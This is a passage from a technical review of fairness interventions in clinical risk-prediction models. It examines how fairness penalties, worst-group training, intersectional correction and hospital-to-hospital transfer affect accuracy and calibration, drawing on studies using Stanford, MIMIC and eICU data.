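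With few exceptions, penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds lowered performance within every group, and the decline grew with $\lambda$. Penalties for demographic parity often had the same effect, but sometimes they changed little, and occasionally they improved performance for a group.

The Stanford readmission models show this range:

- **Age.** At $\lambda = 10$, the equal-opportunity penalty reduced the measured violation of demographic parity from 0.041 to 0.001, but AUROC fell substantially in every age group. The predictions had probably become nearly the same for everyone, which satisfies any of these criteria and is useless for finding patients at risk.
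- **Sex.** The equal-opportunity penalty failed at its own goal. The violation of equal opportunity was 0.0056 without a penalty and 0.0069 at $\lambda = 10$.
- **Race.** Without a penalty, AUROC was 0.80 for patients recorded as "other", 0.78 for Asian, 0.77 for Hispanic, 0.71 for White and 0.66 for Black patients. A demographic parity penalty of 3.6 raised the figure for Black patients to 0.69.

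The improvement for Black patients is uncertain, because a tenth of the cohort would contain only about 45 readmissions among them. But the penalty could plausibly have helped. With few cases to learn from, the network may have fitted accidental patterns in Black patients' records, and pulling its predictions for them towards those for other patients would reduce this overfitting.

The racial figures also suggest why demographic parity sometimes reduced performance less than equalized odds. Readmission rates ranged only from 4.4% to 5.8% across the groups, so the minimum error under parity is at most 1.4 percentage points for any pair. AUROC differed by up to 0.14 between groups, and equalized odds would require removing that difference.

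Before any penalty, the readmission model was well calibrated, overestimating risk by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points in each racial group. As the penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds grew, predicted risks generally became less accurate within groups. Demographic parity penalties often did less damage. Both kinds of penalty could also make the same score correspond to different risks in different groups, and where this effect was large, it mainly affected a few groups. A model's error rates could therefore look fairer while its scores became misleading for some patients.

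Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the loss of accuracy and calibration, and that training with explicit limits on the gaps between groups might reduce it. Their models were ordinary supervised networks, each trained to predict one outcome, without foundation-model pre-training. Pre-training might give small groups a better starting point, so these results are only indirect evidence about how a fairness term in pre-training would affect accuracy and calibration.

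### Levelling down

A performance gap between groups can close because the model gets better for the worse-served group or because it gets worse for the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second case levelling down and criticizes it for harming one group without directly helping the other.

Suppose 100 patients die in each of two groups, and a model catches 80 of the deaths in group A and 60 in group B. Equalising these figures with the least loss of overall accuracy will usually mean catching more deaths in B and fewer in A, for example 70 in each. The model then catches ten more deaths in B, which is a real gain, although it probably comes with more false alarms. It also misses ten more deaths in A, which helps nobody if the hospital could have made the change in B alone.

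The objection is weaker when care is scarce. A hospital with a fixed number of intensive-care beds may have to flag fewer people in group A to flag more in group B. Most penalties, however, do not represent such a limit, and they reward a smaller gap equally whether or not anyone benefits.

Levelling down is easy to miss in published results because a fairness ratio alone can make it look like a success. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a model of loan defaults flagged low-income borrowers 2.8 times as often as high-income ones. A fairness constraint brought the ratio to 0.97, near parity, by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. Given the 2.8 ratio, the original model can have flagged at most 36% of high-income borrowers, so the constraint made their treatment worse.

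Pre-training can have a similar result even without a fairness term. In the heart-failure study by Patel and colleagues, the pre-trained model had a smaller gap between racial groups, but no group benefited from it.

### Training for the worst-served group

An alternative is to make the model as good as possible for the group it serves worst, without requiring equality. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the goal is

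$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to perform better for the worst-served group by giving more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Lowering performance in the best-served group doesn't improve the objective, which depends only on the worst group's loss.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training on everyone's records with five forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and three simpler methods. The simpler methods were training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups in every training batch, and choosing the model version with the best result in its worst-served group. The five prediction tasks were death, long stays and readmission among 212,140 Stanford patients, and death among 21,139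 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU.

Ordinary training was hard to beat. For readmission at Stanford, no method improved on it. For deaths in intensive care, it did best overall and in every group. For deaths at Stanford, where ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.827, there were a few improvements:

- Balanced batches reduced the average calibration error for Black patients by 0.35 percentage points, from 0.65.
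- Choosing models by their worst group's AUROC raised AUROC by 0.007 for women and 0.013 for patients of "other" race, but the worst group's AUROC did not improve, and overall calibration got worse.
- DRO slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 or over.

With so many comparisons, chance could explain some of these results. DRO also made predictions worse for younger patients when the groups were defined by age.

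Part of the difficulty is deciding which group is worst served, because prediction loss tends to be higher where the outcome is more common. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 or over died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that simply predicted each group's average rate would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.171 in the older group and 0.037 in the younger one. DRO would keep giving more weight to the older group even if the model already predicted its outcomes as well as the records allow. One version of DRO subtracts this unavoidable part of the loss, and it reduced performance the least in the younger groups.

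Pfohl and colleagues used large data sets and considered one attribute at a time, so worst-group training might still help with smaller cohorts or severe imbalance. They conclude that better predictions for a group will probably require more patients from that group or more informative measurements. They mention large-scale pre-training as one possible way to get the benefit of a larger sample, which gives some support to broad pre-training, but they did not test it.

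More training data does not necessarily help. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added records from other sources to intensive-care training data. Changes in a group's accuracy were correlated with changes in the gap between the group's average predicted and actual outcome rates. The study therefore recommends choosing sources that correct this gap, whatever their demographic make-up. Recalibration can correct an average prediction that is too high or too low without new records, so a hospital should try it first.

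### Studies that report no loss

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can be made fairer with almost no loss of performance. The researchers predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, using 160,016 visits in MIMIC-IV and 22,222 at Boston Children's Hospital. They defined groups by combining race or ethnicity with gender, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

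One method adjusted finished predictions until they matched the observed admission rates in every group and risk band. In MIMIC-IV, this reduced the average calibration error across groups from 8.3 to 6.5 points. Another method trained the model to lower the highest rate of missed admissions in any group. The average rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5%, while AUROC stayed at 0.85. At the children's hospital, the second method slightly reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flags that are correct at each level of sensitivity, from 0.67 to 0.64.

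These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's bound because neither method aimed for equal flag rates. In MIMIC-IV, 38.8% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 13.7% of visits by Black patients. Demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates, would have made the two groups' error rates add up to at least 25 percentage points. Lett and colleagues rejected demographic parity for this reason. Recalibration, by contrast, corrects mistakes in the predicted risks, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce accuracy.

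Even demographic parity can be achieved with little loss of accuracy if the groups have nearly the same outcome rate. Male and female patients in the Fair Patient Model's cohort do, although the model's accuracy was also too low to fall much further.

A poor starting model can also make it look as if fairness requires no loss of accuracy. *FAIM*, a method for choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy, reduced the equal-opportunity gap on MIMIC-IV emergency records from 0.316 to 0.134, while AUROC fell only from 0.790 to 0.786. But leaving out the demographic inputs alone reduced the gap to 0.159, with an AUROC of 0.787, so about 86% of the reduction was available without the new method. In the same comparison, a method that imposed fairness constraints during training narrowed the gaps by performing poorly for every group.

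Fairness training sometimes appears to raise accuracy. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) shows that this can happen when group proportions differ between the training data and the test population. A fairness constraint may partly correct this mismatch by accident. A proper comparison would first reweight the ordinary model to the test population, then measure how the constraint changes accuracy.

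The choice of accuracy measure also matters. Roy and colleagues set cut-offs to narrow equalized-odds gaps for 16 diseases, with three runs each. The gap shrank in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average, and AUROC rose by 0.004. Changing the cut-offs cannot affect AUROC, so the small rise came from recalibrating the scores within groups beforehand. Any loss of accuracy from the new cut-offs would appear in the number of missed cases and false alarms. Recalibration alone did not narrow the equalized-odds gaps, so better calibration does not necessarily make error rates more equal.

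In a MIMIC-IV experiment by Al Noman and colleagues, the model's accuracy and AUROC stayed high with reweighting, but it missed most deaths in every ethnic group.

Hooman and colleagues report that FAME improves both fairness and accuracy, but for mechanical ventilation, the gate that shrank the equalized-odds gap also lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84. The small gap may also mean little, because 90% of the patients received ventilation. A model that predicted ventilation for everyone would be right for 90% of them and have no equalized-odds gap, but its overall error rate would still differ between groups with different ventilation rates. FAME also has a tiny equalized-odds gap and less even error rates, so it may have been predicting ventilation for nearly everyone.

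There is little direct evidence on how much accuracy or calibration EHR foundation models lose when they are trained to be fair. The 2025 benchmarks by Jeanselme and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measure gaps between groups, but neither compares the same model trained with and without a fairness term. The adversary in *Hurtful Words* reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also failed to hide patients' sex, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by hiding it successfully. FairTFM lost accuracy, but mostly on census data rather than health records.

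## Whether fairness carries over to new tasks, subgroups and hospitals

Fairness corrections reduce accuracy, and this loss would be easier to accept if the corrections carried over to new settings. Zemel and colleagues hoped that a fair representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", so that one correction would work for everyone who later used the representation. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, call this "basically a futile effort". Their proofs concern worst cases, however, and how much fairness carries over in practice depends on whether the prediction task, the groups being compared or the hospital changes.

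### New tasks

If the outcome changes but the patients stay the same, demographic parity carries over because its definition doesn't involve the outcome, but equalized odds generally does not. The earlier example showed this for death and readmission, and Lechner and colleagues prove a general version. For any two different outcomes, unless each is equally common in both groups, no representation can allow perfect predictions of both outcomes and also guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

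A predictor can satisfy equalized odds for one outcome and violate it for another. Suppose that within a year 20% of group A die and 30% are readmitted to hospital, while in group B 10% die and 15% are readmitted. Suppose also that everyone who dies was readmitted first. A perfect predictor of death then satisfies equalized odds for readmission, because in both groups it flags two-thirds of the patients who are readmitted and none of the others. But a perfect predictor of readmission violates equalized odds for death. It flags everyone who dies in both groups, but it also flags 12.5% of the survivors in A (10 of every 80) and only 5.6% of those in B (5 of every 90).

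Real patient vectors are far from allowing perfect predictions, and a team that wants to predict death would not normally use a readmission model. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the proofs for demographic parity rule out a guarantee for every possible task, but not fairness on a specific one. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that vectors can approximately guarantee several fairness criteria even for unknown tasks. However, where outcome rates differ, making the vectors fairer conflicts with making them separate the outcomes well.

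Demographic parity also may not carry over to a new task, because the task often covers a different set of patients. In the Columbia benchmark, the diagnosis tasks covered only people who already had risk factors. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a high-risk vector and 300 have diabetes. If 150 of the 200 high-risk patients in A are diabetic but only 60 of the 200 in B, a diabetes model that flags this vector will select 50% of A's diabetic patients and 20% of B's. The vector is equally common in both groups overall, but not among patients with diabetes.

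Adding a fair input can also introduce unfairness. Lechner and colleagues prove that two features can each be perfectly fair alone but completely unfair together. For example, the first feature could be a coin toss for each patient, and the second could repeat the result for women and reverse it for men. Neither feature alone reveals anything about sex, but together they reveal it exactly, because they match for women and differ for men. A hospital that adds its own variables to a fair vector therefore has to test the combination for fairness.

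A correction can still help with new tasks. In the Heritage Health experiment, it reduced the average gap over ten new tasks but did not eliminate it.

### New subgroups

Developers usually correct for one attribute at a time. The table shows what can go wrong, using a made-up model and four groups with 100 deaths each.

| Deaths caught | Before | After a correction for sex |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 80 |
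| Black men | 80 | 80 |
| White women | 70 | 90 |
| Black women | 70 | 70 |
| Gap between the sexes | 10 points | 0 |
| Gap between Black and White patients | 0 | 10 points |

The correction could close the gap between the sexes by improving predictions only for White women. Black women would gain nothing, and a new racial gap would appear. This could easily happen if most women in the training data were White, since improving predictions for them would be the quickest way to raise the average for women.

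According to Al Noman and colleagues, Yoon and Kwak (2026) found in *Single-axis fairness interventions produce asymmetric cross-axis effects in clinical prediction* that correcting mortality models in MIMIC-IV for race or gender alone can change fairness on the other attribute, and that the result depends on the metric. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, call the same concern in language models "bias spillover".

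The obvious remedy is intersectional correction, which adjusts for groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as Asian women, instead of for each attribute separately. Lett and colleagues compared the two approaches in models of emergency admission, for recalibrating predictions and for training that reduces missed admissions.

| Average over combined groups | No correction | Attributes corrected separately | Combinations corrected |
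|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, MIMIC-IV | 8.3 points | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 11.1 points | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Missed admissions, MIMIC-IV | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Fairness for single attributes carried over only partly to combinations of attributes. Correcting for each attribute separately achieved about half of the possible improvement in calibration in MIMIC-IV and about four-fifths at the children's hospital. Correcting for race and ethnicity helped the combined groups more than correcting for gender did.

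The results for small groups are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. For American Indian or Alaska Native men, who account for 0.1% of visits in MIMIC-IV, correcting for combinations of attributes instead of each attribute separately reduced the calibration error from 11.9 to 9.7 points, with a p-value below 0.001. But the 95% intervals overlap widely (6.0 to 16.3 and 3.3 to 15.9). The p-value comes from 100 random splits of the same visits, so it is evidence that the improvement was consistent across those splits. It is much weaker evidence that the improvement would recur in new patients. The main analysis also ignored groups with less than 0.1% of visits, which is about 80 visits in the half of the data used for training.

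*FAIM* gives some further support, having reduced gaps across combinations of race and sex in emergency data from both Boston and Singapore.

### Retraining the last layer on 30 balanced groups

Al Noman and colleagues tested whether a hospital could leave a representation unchanged and correct only the classifier on top of it. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict death from 17,883 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, 12.0% of which ended in death. The network turns each stay into a vector of 128 numbers. These vectors are not strictly pre-trained, because the network learned from death labels, but the correction would work the same way on pre-trained ones.

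The procedure had four steps:

1. Sort the training patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity (five categories), gender (two) and insurance (three).
2. Draw the same number of patients from each combination, limited by the size of the smallest. Ignore whether they died.
3. Freeze the network up to the 128 numbers and discard its last layer.
4. Train a new classifier on the balanced sample.

Leaving deaths out of the balancing means death rates can still differ between groups in the sample, unlike in FairPlay or the Kamiran–Calders method. This choice also avoids splitting patients into as many as 60 groups, some with hardly any deaths.

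The balanced sample must have been small. The smallest combination had nine patients among the 4,400 test stays. If the training data had similar proportions, the sample contained about 37 patients from each combination, or 1,100 in all. The researchers used this sample to fit a classifier with nearly 200,000 weights, which replaced a layer with 129. They did not train the same classifier on a random sample of the same size, so it is unclear whether any change came from the balancing or from the new classifier.

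The median false-positive rate (the rate of false alarms) fell from about 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients, from 31% to 23% for those on Medicare (US public insurance, mainly for people aged 65 or over), and from 23% to 18% for everyone else. This narrowed the gap between Medicare patients and the others from 8 points to 5. The true-positive rates in these groups stayed at around 80% or higher.

Reweighting the training patients brought false alarms close to zero in every group, but the resulting model missed most of the deaths. Its median true-positive rate was about 0.15 to 0.45 across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods. A hospital that compared the models only on false alarms would have chosen the reweighted one.

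The cut-off probably explains much of this. All the models flagged patients with a score above 50%. The classifier trained on the balanced sample flagged about 780 White patients, of whom 227 (29%) died. If its scores were calibrated, at least half would have died, so it greatly overestimates risk. The original model raised even more false alarms, so it probably overestimates risk too. The reweighted model still had a high AUROC, so a lower cut-off would probably have identified many of the deaths it missed.

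The researchers then examined subgroups within the ethnic groups. The table gives some of the balanced classifier's results for Black patients, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Group | Deaths | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 41 | 33 (80.5%) | 66–90% |
| Black women on Medicare | 18 | 17 (94.4%) | 74–99% |
| Black men on Medicare | 11 | 8 (72.7%) | 43–90% |
| Black women with other insurance | 5 | 2 (40.0%) | 12–77% |

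The 40.0% figure is based on only five deaths, and catching one more would have raised it to 60%. An exact test comparing this group with the group at 94.4% gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, 17 of the combinations had at least five deaths, which makes 136 possible pairs, and some of those would differ this much by chance. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the model fails Black women with other insurance, but it is a reason to collect more data on them.

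The differences in false alarms are better supported, because far more patients survived than died. Among White patients, the false-positive rate was 15.3% for women with other insurance and 23.0% for men on Medicare, a difference of more than three standard errors. Among both White patients and those of "other" ethnicity, false alarms were more common for Medicare patients than for patients of the same sex with other insurance. Age is a likely reason, since older patients have higher risks and more of the survivors among them will score above a fixed cut-off. A comparison by ethnicity alone would hide these differences by averaging over sex and insurance.

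Al Noman and colleagues give results for the 30 combinations only with the balanced classifier. The most important comparison, with an unbalanced classifier, is missing, so their study cannot show whether balancing the combinations made the model any fairer between them.

Sparse data are a common obstacle to intersectional analysis. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, an evaluation of a hospital warning system already in use, left out this analysis because there were too few events. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of 63 metrics, identifies intersectionality and uncertainty measurement as gaps. Each added attribute shrinks the groups further. Splitting the 30 combinations into three age bands would leave an average of five or six deaths per group in the MIMIC-IV test set.

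### How a new patient mix breaks fairness

A model can become unfair at a new hospital without any change to its weights. Suppose it catches 90% of deaths from sepsis and 50% of deaths from stroke, regardless of the patient's group. If a share $s$ of a group's deaths are from sepsis and the rest from stroke, the group's true-positive rate is

$$0.9s + 0.5(1-s)$$

At the hospital where the model was trained, sepsis causes half of the deaths in both groups, so the model catches 70% of deaths in each and equal opportunity holds. At a second hospital, sepsis causes 80% of the deaths in group A and 20% in group B. There, the same model catches 82% of deaths in A and 58% in B.

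Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when a gap is certain to stay the same. For demographic parity, the model's inputs must have the same distribution at both hospitals within each group. For equalized odds, they must have the same distribution within each group among patients with the same outcome. The inputs can be a patient's record or a representation of it. Different kinds of change therefore have different effects:

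| What differs at the new hospital | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Holds | Holds |
| Only how common the outcome is in each group | Can fail | Holds |
| The kinds of patient within a group and outcome | Can fail | Can fail |

The second row assumes that patients who die look the same at both hospitals, as do survivors. If the death rate in group A rises from 20% to 30%, a model with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 31% of the group instead of 24%, but its error rates stay the same.

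Lechner and colleagues prove that for any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, some population exists in which its flag rates are extremely unequal. The proof picks a population in which every patient from one group is flagged and none from the other are. Real hospitals don't differ that much. Their example is a bank branch whose applicants come from two groups in different proportions than in the training data, but that difference alone would not alter either group's flag rate, which depends on who the applicants within the group are.

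### Tests across wards and hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues found that fairness can fail to carry over even between units of the same hospital. They trained a recurrent network to predict stays of more than three days, using 17,641 MIMIC-III patients from general medical and surgical intensive-care units, and applied it to 10,442 patients in the hospital's two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the groups affected changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units.

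Next, they adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds between age groups in the general units:

| | General units: before | After | Cardiac units: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups | 7 points | 0.8 | about 7 | 11.4 |
| Equalized-odds gap | about 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The correction worked almost perfectly where the researchers fitted it but made the model less fair elsewhere. Adjusting for demographic parity did not carry over either.

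To find out why, the researchers tested each part of the data for differences between the units, after weighting patients so that the known causes of that part matched. The cardiac patients were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. Several existing illnesses differed even among patients of the same age and sex, and so did treatments. After accounting for all of these, the researchers detected no further difference in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. Having so many differences rules out the simple remedies. For example, one published method keeps only the inputs whose relationships are stable across sites, which would have left no usable inputs here.

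This result covers one outcome and one split of one hospital's patients, and heart patients differ from other intensive-care patients more than patients at two similar hospitals might differ from each other. The researchers also corrected predictions rather than a representation. But their conditions apply equally to patient vectors, and they saw a similar failure between countries. A model that diagnosed skin conditions from photographs had an age gap of 1.05 points on US patients and 12.86 points on patients in Colombia.

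Yang and colleagues' test of a COVID-19 screening model is closer to what a hospital would face. Adversarial training at Oxford nearly halved the spread in true-positive rates between ethnic groups there. It barely changed the spread at three other hospital groups, though it did no obvious harm.

Adding records from other hospitals does not reliably improve fairness. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* trained models for each of 12 eICU hospitals on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. At one hospital, extra data from any source raised accuracy overall and for both White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients of "other" ethnicity. There was no significant link between a group's accuracy and how much the new data raised its share of the training set. Choosing hospitals where the group's patients were most similar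 to those at the original hospital did not reliably help either. Some of this may be noise, since each test used only 400 patients. If a group made up a tenth of them, one prediction would change its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

The evidence on EHR foundation models is mostly about accuracy. Zheng writes that these models routinely perform worse when moved between institutions. The Stanford-to-Columbia test by Jeanselme and colleagues is consistent with this but did not compare demographic groups. Zheng also notes that nobody has systematically studied how similar two hospitals' patients must be for adapting a model to work better than training a new one.

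Until someone does, a hospital that adopts a representation from elsewhere has to measure fairness on its own patients. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data from the intended site early, running the model there without letting it affect care, and continuing to monitor it after it goes into use. A hospital needs roughly 60 deaths in each group to estimate a true-positive rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. At the death rate in the MIMIC-IV test set, that means about 550 intensive-care stays per group. Black women with other insurance died less often, so that group would need about 1,300 stays, and the test set had 106.
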